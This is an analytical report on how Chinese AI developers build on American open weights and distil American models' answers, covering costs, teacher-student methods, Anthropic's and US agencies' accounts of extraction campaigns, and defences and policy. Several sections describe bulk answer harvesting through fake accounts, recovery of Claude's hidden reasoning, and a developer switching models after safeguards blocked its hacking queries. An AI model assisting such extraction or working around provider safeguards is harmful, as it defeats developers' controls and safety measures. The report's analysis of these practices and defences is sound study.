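Cursor is already moving away from Moonshot's weights by training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* suggests it may not need Moonshot for much longer. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, which came out in July, was also "trained alongside Cursor", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's history supports the fear that published weights help a rival become independent, since it practised on Moonshot's model before starting its own. But the weights alone weren't enough, because Cursor also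 needed SpaceXAI's data centre.

### How quickly rivals copy a method

Rivals can copy a method without the weights, and sometimes before the inventor has published the details. In late 2020 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training techniques. The team released its own system, RoseTTAFold, on the day DeepMind published the full paper.

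RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, so the missing details may not fully explain its lower score.

Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its weights or recipe. Several developers released their own within months, including DeepSeek, whose R1 came out in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although it calls the o1 figure speculative. It has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. The followers were probably further behind than these intervals suggest, because OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

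A research manager will hesitate to spend months on an idea that may fail, but much less once a competitor has shown that it works. OpenAI could not have sold o1 without revealing that its idea worked. Keeping the details secret may delay rivals by months, but the two cases give little reason to expect a delay of years.

Even with complete instructions, a follower has to train its own model. In Epoch AI's example, training takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI also cites an economic study which found that a 10% rise in other companies' research on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. The comparison with AI is loose, but Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

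### Why copying runs both ways

When a company publishes a method, rivals in both the United States and China can use it. DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. The American company Cursor adopted a version of it, along with a correction that other researchers had proposed, and then published its own results. Cursor reported, for example, that discarding attempts that ran too long had not helped in small-scale tests, so DeepSeek no longer has to run that experiment.

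Researchers also move both to and from organizations with more compute. Epoch AI cites people who left OpenAI for Mistral, a French developer with less compute, and academics who joined companies with far more than any university. The companies with the most compute can also test a borrowed idea at full scale sooner than its inventor can.

The exchange is uneven, because closed developers read what open ones publish and reveal less in return. Lambert thinks the closed American developers gain less from it, because they are some months ahead and have already solved many of the problems they read about. If he is right, publishing a method helps most when the reader is slightly behind the author, and a leading American developer has more to lose by publishing than a Chinese one, even though both have the same readers.

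### The forty-to-one estimate

Matsuoka estimates that a frontier training run costs roughly 40 times as much as matching the previous frontier from an open base. The estimate is based on two assumed costs for 2026, $1.5 billion for a frontier run and $40 million for a "good-enough" model produced by reinforcement learning and distillation on top of published weights, which give a ratio of 37.5.

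The paper then projects both costs to 2030. Developers of frontier models use 2.5 times as much compute each year while its price falls by 25%, and followers' costs drop by 40% a year:

- Frontier run: $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ $18.5 billion
- Follower: $40 million × 0.6⁴ ≈ $5.2 million

By then the ratio is about 3,600. If a shortage of memory chips limits the fall in compute prices to 10% a year, the ratio reaches 7,400. Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the ratio over four years, and today's ratio depends on them too. If we halve the cost Matsuoka assumes for a frontier run and double the spending assumed for a follower, today's ratio is about nine.

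$40 million may be too low for a broadly capable model. Harvey spent much less on computing but improved its model only at legal work. Cursor used nearly six times the compute of its base model to get close to the leaders in programming. Neither company had to pay for its base model, and Matsuoka's figure also leaves out that cost. Omitting it is reasonable for estimating what a follower saves, but the ratio therefore doesn't compare two ways of building a model from scratch.

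The estimate is weak evidence of what American developers risk by publishing, because it combines published weights with distillation and nobody can tell how much of the saving comes from each. The two sums also buy different things, since the follower gets a model at the previous frontier and the leader gets one at the new frontier. How much the follower's model hurts the leader depends on how many customers are satisfied with the older level of ability.

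### What open developers save together

In arguing for publishing, Lambert estimates that research and development uses about 80% of the compute behind a leading model. When Chinese developers publish detailed technical reports, they learn from one another which ideas are worth trying and can spend less on testing them. This could let them keep going for longer than their budgets suggest.

In a made-up example, four developers each plan to spend 80 on experiments and 20 on a final run. Half of each developer's spending on experiments goes to ones that all four are running. If they split those equally and share the results, each spends 40 on its own experiments, 10 on its part of the shared ones and 20 on the final run, so its total falls from 100 to 70.

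Real savings are probably smaller, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their research compute outside final training runs, despite having access to everything their Chinese rivals had published. Results also transfer imperfectly, because developers use different chips, data and software. Lambert says this is why Chinese companies have not agreed on a single base model, which would save them even more. He adds that companies often take shared tools and keep their improvements private, which leaves less for others to use.

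Open models also differ from ordinary open-source software, whose users find and fix faults and so share the cost of maintenance. Users of an open model cannot repair its weights in the same way. The developer still pays almost the whole cost of making the model and benefits later from what other developers discover and publish. The arrangement therefore depends on several developers being at a similar level and continuing to publish.

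### From Llama to Kimi

Meta's Llama is the clearest example of American weights helping Chinese developers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies hurried to produce their own models. Meinhardt and colleagues write that many began with Llama's weights and design. They did not depend on Llama for long. A little over two years after ChatGPT appeared, DeepSeek released R1, built on its own base model. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models, some of them based on Llama 3.

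Llama presumably saved Chinese developers time, but nobody knows how much. Without it, they might have started a few months later or used European models. Llama was also less capable than the best closed models of its day, so it shows what a rival gains from a useful base model, not what it would gain from a frontier model.

Developers now mostly adapt Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. That month, 63% of new adapted models on the site were built on Chinese ones. Sequoia cites the ATOM Project, which tracks open models, as finding that Qwen alone accounted for 69% of new adaptations by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. These counts give a student project the same weight as a commercial product, so they are better evidence of developers' preferences than of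 business use.

Several products show what Western companies have taken:

| Company | Chinese model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (US) | Kimi K2.5 | Base for Composer 2 and 2.5 |
| Harvey (US) | Kimi K3 | Base for Tenet |
| Harvey (US) | GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 | Bases for separate tools that review documents and search a firm's files |
| Cognition (US) and Cosine (UK) | Kimi models | Bases for programming agents |
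| Thinking Machines (US) | DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5 | Source of part of Inkling's design, and of example data |

The entries for Cognition and Cosine come from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an interest in publicizing such cases. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also concluded that the borrowing goes both ways.

Harvey's choice is striking because OpenAI is one of its investors. According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey had for years sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built Tenet to depend on them less.

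Sequoia, another of Harvey's investors, believes that most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found, however, that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, though several executives were experimenting with them.

### Publishing the strongest American weights

No leading American developer publishes the weights of its strongest model, so the full effect of doing so must be inferred from cases such as Llama and Kimi, where the published model was behind the frontier.

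A frontier model would give downloaders a better starting point. In the comparison Thinking Machines published in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 80% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and the best open model listed solved 62%. With Fable 5's weights, a Chinese company could have matched Fable 5's performance as soon as it got the model running. It would still have needed enough chips to serve its customers, and export controls make chips harder to buy.

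The Chinese company's advantage from a published model would shrink over time if the American developer kept its next model private. The company would have a stronger model to improve and better outputs to train its own models on, but it would lack the data and experiments used to develop the published model and would need its own research to go further. If the American developer published every new model on release, Chinese companies would not have to catch up, because any of them with enough chips could offer the same model within days or weeks.

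## What a rival gains by training on another model's answers

The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, but they sell the models' answers, which a rival can use to train its own model. This form of distillation costs far less than a frontier training run, though it still leaves the rival with a good deal of work. American officials, Chinese developers and outside researchers disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains.

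### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer first chooses which tasks to give the other model, because its own model will improve mainly at the work the examples cover. The developer can write the tasks, collect them from users or build them from public material. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles and gave them to American models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

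The developer then sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers. On a hard problem, the developer's model learns little from the final answer alone. It learns more from the reasoning that led to the answer, or from the full record of a longer job, such as which files the teacher opened to repair a program, what it changed and how the tests came out. DeepSeek's R1 showed its reasoning to every user, whereas Anthropic shows customers only a summary of Claude's. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had each recovered some of Claude's hidden reasoning.

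A teacher model's answers include mistakes that the student model would copy, so the developer filters the answers. Software can check a mathematical result or run a program against tests, but people or a second model have to judge other work. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that started from about 5,000 selected answers by OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a more laborious method at Xidian University, where a team took eight responses to each question from an older OpenAI model and corrected the weak ones by hand.

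During training, the student's weights change so that each token of the saved answers becomes more probable. Learning this way is much quicker than trial and error. A student that solves hard problems on one attempt in a hundred needs about 100 attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. The developer has already paid for the experiments and practice that raised the teacher's success rate, and a rival that buys the answers does not pay for that work again.

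In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the student is trained on its own attempts. Its earlier training on the teacher's answers has raised its success rate, so more of these attempts earn a reward it can learn from. The teacher can still help by writing practice tasks or grading attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide.

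### What the answers save

When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compared the results on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader and easier set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
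| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability with about a twentieth of its total parameters. It needs nearly as much computation per token, though, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Smaller students lost more, and their losses varied by test. The 7-billion-parameter model scored less than five points below R1 on MATH but more than 22 points below it on GPQA. MATH was too easy to separate the stronger models, and GPQA also requires knowledge of science, which a small model has less room to store. GPQA questions have four options, so the smallest student's 33.8% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

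Epoch AI also estimated that an ordinary model would need several times as much computation in its main training to match the students' scores on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much to match them on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts the larger figure because the two differ so widely, so it looked for savings that held across many abilities at once. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it could have saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are another possible example. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models are clearly worse at recalling facts.

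Epoch AI infers a severalfold saving from these cases but acknowledges that the estimate is weak. One case is measured in tokens and the other in parameters, and it is unclear how either translates into compute. Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune a distilled model to particular tests, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The difference in size matters less to a company like Moonshot, which trains very large models, but Moonshot sees less of Claude's reasoning than DeepSeek saw of its own model's.

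The answers themselves are cheap. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens, and estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Nathan Lambert thinks that much could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, and Epoch AI agrees. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists the price of output from Claude Opus 4.8 as $25 per million tokens. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost

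*100,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $25 = $2.5 million*

and 4 billion would cost $100,000. Prompts cost another $5 per million tokens, and they can be long in programming work, where each request often repeats the record of everything done so far. If the prompts were ten times as long as the answers, the bill for 100 billion tokens of answers would rise to $7.5 million. That is half of one percent of the $1.5 billion that Matsuoka assumes for a frontier training run.

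Training on another model's answers takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters, one pass through 100 billion tokens takes 2.2 × 10²² operations, just over 0.5% of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1. But the rival still has to build or download a capable base model before it can use the answers, and run reinforcement learning afterwards.

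This is a bad bargain for the company selling the answers. Even $7.5 million is less than 0.05% of the revenue Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, and the seller could lose far more in sales if a rival catches up slightly sooner. The seller may also receive only part of the money, or none, because some of the accounts that Anthropic traced to distillers used stolen cards and credentials.

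### Where imitation breaks down

Copying works best when answers are short. In a long task, each step depends on the ones before it, and the saved examples contain only situations that a competent teacher got into. Once the student does something the teacher would not have done, such as editing the wrong file, it faces a situation its examples never covered, and one mistake can lead to more. If the chance of leaving the teacher's path is *ε* at every step, the chance of leaving it at some point in a task of *T* steps is

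*1 − (1 − ε)^T*

When *ε* is 0.5%, the student leaves the path in about 10% of 20-step tasks and 63% of 200-step tasks. Halving *ε* only lowers the second figure to 39%. Leaving the path doesn't always mean failing, because a student can often recover or find a different route to the same result. But the calculation helps explain how a student can come close to its teacher on exam questions and do much worse on jobs that take hours.

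Kimi K3 fits that pattern. It came close to the leading models on general tests but fell far behind them in the British and American institutes' long simulated network attack. Distillation may explain the gap, but so may the American companies' safeguards, which make good answers about hacking harder to collect.

Developers can reduce the problem with on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own attempts. The student writes a response, mistakes included. At each point in that response, the teacher calculates how probable it considers every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In one common version the student reduces

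*Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]*

at every point in its own text, where *q* again stands for the student's probabilities and *p* for the teacher's. The sum falls to zero when the two agree. A student that has opened the wrong file thus learns what the teacher would do next from there.

DeepSeek used this method in the last stage of training V4, but the teachers were its own models. Its summary of V4 describes training separate experts for different fields, then combining them into one model through on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* lists mathematics, coding and tasks in which the model acts as an agent among the fields. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that DeepSeek compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary and loaded the teachers' weights when it needed them. DeepSeek does not have the weights of Claude or GPT-5.5,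 so neither could have been a teacher at this stage. The heavy use of distillation described in V4's technical report is therefore not an admission that DeepSeek copied American models. American answers could still have entered earlier, because each expert was first trained on examples from its field, which a developer can get from anywhere.

A rival without the teacher's weights can use a rougher substitute, sending the teacher its own model's conversations and training on the replies. Anthropic reported that Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Moonshot all fed Claude conversations between their users and their own models. The replies are plain text rather than probabilities, so each one contains less information. As the rival's model improves, it also makes different mistakes and needs new answers, so the rival needs continuing access to the teacher rather than one large batch of replies.

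Reinforcement learning can teach a student model to recover from its mistakes without a teacher model. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to need large-scale reinforcement learning, and the software environments in which models practise, regardless of what they distil. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that, in the longer term, developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

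### The campaigns that Anthropic and American agencies describe

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and a reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The June and September figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

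| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | September figure per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
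| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The September report describes other sources for the last two companies. MiniMax allegedly set up a company that resold access to American models so it could keep the users' exchanges, and SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%.

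Anthropic has the best view of its own traffic, but it also has a commercial reason to accuse these companies. Its counts also include much that isn't training data. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as their own. That would have improved their service whether or not they trained on the replies, and Anthropic could establish only that Moonshot saved some of them. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering on its training systems. Most of the exchanges attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June were used to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the split between companies is less certain than the table suggests.

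The US government made a wider accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The advisory covers several American developers, while Anthropic can observe only the use of Claude.

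Some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain why newer models appear on the list, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had not been released in the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI itself had published. China's Commerce Ministry says the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

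Chinese sources provide better evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from university experiments into industry. Companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate examples in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the examples before training smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the same. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because companies could use one expensive query repeatedly.

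These documents provide less information about the strongest Chinese models. The projects that Reuters describes in detail mostly trained small models, using teacher models that are now old. Cheung, who reviewed dozens of Chinese papers, estimates that one to two years pass between such work and its publication. The practice is not limited to China either. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

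### From the number of queries to the ability gained

The three agencies argue that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, citing the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can send many queries and gain little from them, and the published counts are a poor guide to which companies have the best models.

Sokhansanj used the February figures to question whether the number of exchanges explains how strong a rival's models are. DeepSeek had made 150,000 exchanges with Claude and MiniMax 13 million, yet DeepSeek's models were among China's most powerful. He suggested that DeepSeek's use of Claude might have been no more than what every AI company does. The September report undermines that suggestion, since it attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. But DeepSeek had released V4 in April, so the July exchanges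 cannot explain how good V4 was. Newer figures raise the same doubt about volume. Between May and July, Alibaba made more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot's K3 ranked highest among Chinese models on Artificial Analysis' index in July.

A low number of exchanges does not prove innocence, either. Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax implies about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have contained more than a billion tokens, over a quarter of the amount needed to distil R1. The February figure also covers only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek also used GPT, Gemini and Grok.

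A model probably learns much more from the first examples of a skill than from the ten-millionth. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were. If that finding is correct, the difference between 20 million exchanges and 150 million may matter little.

To measure the gain properly, researchers would train one copy of a base model on American answers and another on the best substitute, then compare them. The result would depend heavily on the choice of substitute. A Chinese developer without access to Claude could still use answers from open models a few months behind, pay experts to write examples or spend more on reinforcement learning, so American answers are worth only what they add beyond those alternatives. Chinese developers could run this comparison on their own models but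 have little reason to publish the result. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI investigate how much distillation contributes, at least to dangerous abilities.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Committee on Homeland Security concluded, after a joint investigation with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The Homeland Security committee drew partly on the agencies' advisory, so its conclusion is not fully independent of theirs. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese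 advances depended "in significant part" on such extraction. Cheung is highly critical of distillation but judges its role important but not decisive, and Taboga considers its effectiveness an open question.

The official's claim also assumes that the gap has narrowed, but Epoch AI's measurements don't clearly show this, and on its index the lag has stayed roughly constant. Distillation may instead have kept the gap from growing while American developers spent about ten times as much on compute as Chinese ones. A severalfold saving from distillation would offset much of that disadvantage, and Chinese engineers would have to make up the rest.

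On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July.

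Xian's dates rule out Fable 5 as a teacher for most of K3's training, but not for the final stage. A company can collect and train on a few billion tokens quickly, and Anthropic reported that MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for months beforehand.

In September the agencies repeated the accusation, stating that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. But Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and it describes Z.ai as the company targeting Fable. The agencies may have had information from other sources. Anthropic did attribute 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, which includes the weeks before K3's launch. The evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's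 answers is therefore much stronger than it was when the researchers objected. How much those answers improved K3 is still unknown.

Tests on finished models haven't settled the matter. Cheung describes a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Such replies are weak evidence that a company trained on another model's answers, because chatbots' answers are common on the web and a model can pick up their phrases there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that can carry over to a model trained on that text. Finding one would be better evidence that a company trained on American models' text, but it would not measure how much the new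 model learned from it.

More can be learned from cases in which a Chinese developer matched an American model whose answers it could not have copied. The public cannot use Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil them. Yet the House committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's December tests.

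Chinese developers could still have learned from other American models. The agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026 from GPT-5.5, one of the two models behind that spring's sudden jump in hacking ability. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect hacking solutions from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's leading model. But Z.ai could also have used the same hacking puzzles for reinforcement learning, since software can check whether an attack worked. If it did both, even Z.ai might struggle to tell how much of the improvement came from the American answers.

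## What happened when Chinese developers' access was tightened

American developers began restricting Chinese companies' access to their models' answers well before 2026, first by contract and later by technical means. The US government joined the effort in April 2026. By late November, people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot were telling reporters that the defences had slowed both companies. But an American rule on overseas data centres had just taken effect, and it could also cause delays.

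### How developers restricted access

The oldest defence is a contract clause. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. The clause takes little effort to add and gives the company grounds to close an account or sue, but it deters only people who intend to follow it. It also binds people who pose no threat. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that American university teams built two early chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, using text from OpenAI's models. The Stanford team behind Alpaca ruled out commercial use, partly because of OpenAI's terms.

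Anthropic never sold Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it stopped selling to any company more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever it was based. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore loses access along with Alibaba, although the studio has no use for a frontier model of its own. Determined buyers can still get access. According to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026), the American security agencies' September advisory described grey-market "transfer stations" and premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

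Developers also hide their models' reasoning, the most useful part to copy, or show only a summary. Honest customers pay for the hidden tokens but can't read them to see where an answer went wrong, and outside researchers lose a way to study how the model works. The protection is incomplete, since Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had recovered some of Claude's hidden reasoning. OpenAI has said that users linked to Moonshot tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

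The next defence is to find and block accounts that collect answers in bulk, but this is hard to do without also blocking honest customers. Suppose a developer has ten million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 23,750 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so about four out of five flagged accounts are innocent. Safety researchers are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they also send thousands of systematic questions, some about dangerous subjects. The developer can review flagged accounts by hand or ask customers to prove who they are, but both take time and put some people off.

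A distiller that loses its accounts at one company can open new ones at another. By early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from an American think tank, says antitrust and privacy law may prevent companies from cooperating fully. If one company mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, the others may do the same. The arrangement did not stop Moonshot from switching to other companies' models. Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy.

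### The government's response

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios issued a White House memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The administration said it would share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold distillers accountable. It also acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, judged these steps reasonable but far too weak to stop Chinese developers, and likened them to America's ineffective responses to 20 years of intellectual-property theft. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with their host governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

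IAPS found three gaps in the memorandum. Kratsios did not connect distillation with export controls on chips, deal with Chinese companies renting American chips abroad, or say how the government would punish anyone. The November rule addresses the overseas rentals.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in Congress on 15 April, would have the Commerce Department identify companies that distil American models without permission, along with the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. The president could also freeze their assets. The bill would also create a public list of offenders and a voluntary channel for developers to send information to the Commerce Department.

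The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April. It would still have to pass the full House and the Senate. The same day, the committee advanced two related bills on chipmaking equipment and the diversion of chips rather than distillation. Even if the Huizenga bill passed Congress, being put on the Entity List would be an indirect penalty. A listed company would find it harder to buy chips and other American goods, but it could keep collecting the models' answers through resellers.

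### Whether distillation breaks the law

Nobody has established that distillation is illegal in itself. Fudan University says there is no clear precedent on whether it infringes a competitor's intellectual property. As late as 17 November 2026, the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle ran Reuters' investigation of Chinese distillation with a photo caption saying the practice "is not illegal".

A developer could sue for breach of contract, but the customer who accepted the terms may be a shell company or someone using a stolen identity. A copyright claim would be awkward for an AI company. In June 2025 a California court ruled, in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic, that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, and a Chinese company that had paid for Claude's answers could make much the same argument. Trade-secret law covers secrets obtained by improper means, and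 in the United States it generally lets people study a product to work out how it was made. Using fake accounts or tricks to expose hidden reasoning may count as improper means, but asking ordinary questions does not.

IAPS wants Congress to declare that companies identified under the Huizenga bill have taken part in significant trade-secret theft, making them liable to sanctions under a 2022 law. This amendment would be much less useful if existing law already clearly covered distillation. The stolen payment cards that Anthropic found are a simpler legal matter, because using them is fraud whatever the buyer does with the model's answers.

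### The delays reported in November 2026

On 26 November, Reuters published the closest thing yet to a test of these measures. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries Reuters' account of Z.ai and Moonshot. The estimate for DeepSeek comes from The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), which gives no source for the figure.

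| Company | Reported effect | Cause given | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5, planned for November, slips to the end of the year | Partly safeguards against distillation | The November date had nearly passed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 slips again, to early 2027 or later | The November rule | Forecast |
| Moonshot | Work slows, by an unstated amount | Safeguards | Yes, according to one source |
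| Moonshot | Gap between major releases grows from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | Forecast |
| DeepSeek | Lag behind the frontier grows from 3–6 months to 9 | Complete loss of distillation | Forecast |

Only the first and third entries describe something that had already happened. The DeepSeek estimate is also conditional, which is easy to miss. In a headline in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) gave nine months as the possible gap and blamed export controls and China's still-maturing chips as well as the distillation crackdown.

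If DeepSeek's researchers are right, answers from American models put the company three to six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. That is a substantial benefit, but DeepSeek could still build strong models without them. It matters a great deal whether the lag would stop at nine months. A developer that made no progress would fall another month behind every month, so a lag of three to six months would reach nine within half a year. A developer that could keep pace by its own efforts might settle at nine months. The reported estimate doesn't specify when the lag would reach nine months, so it fits both cases.

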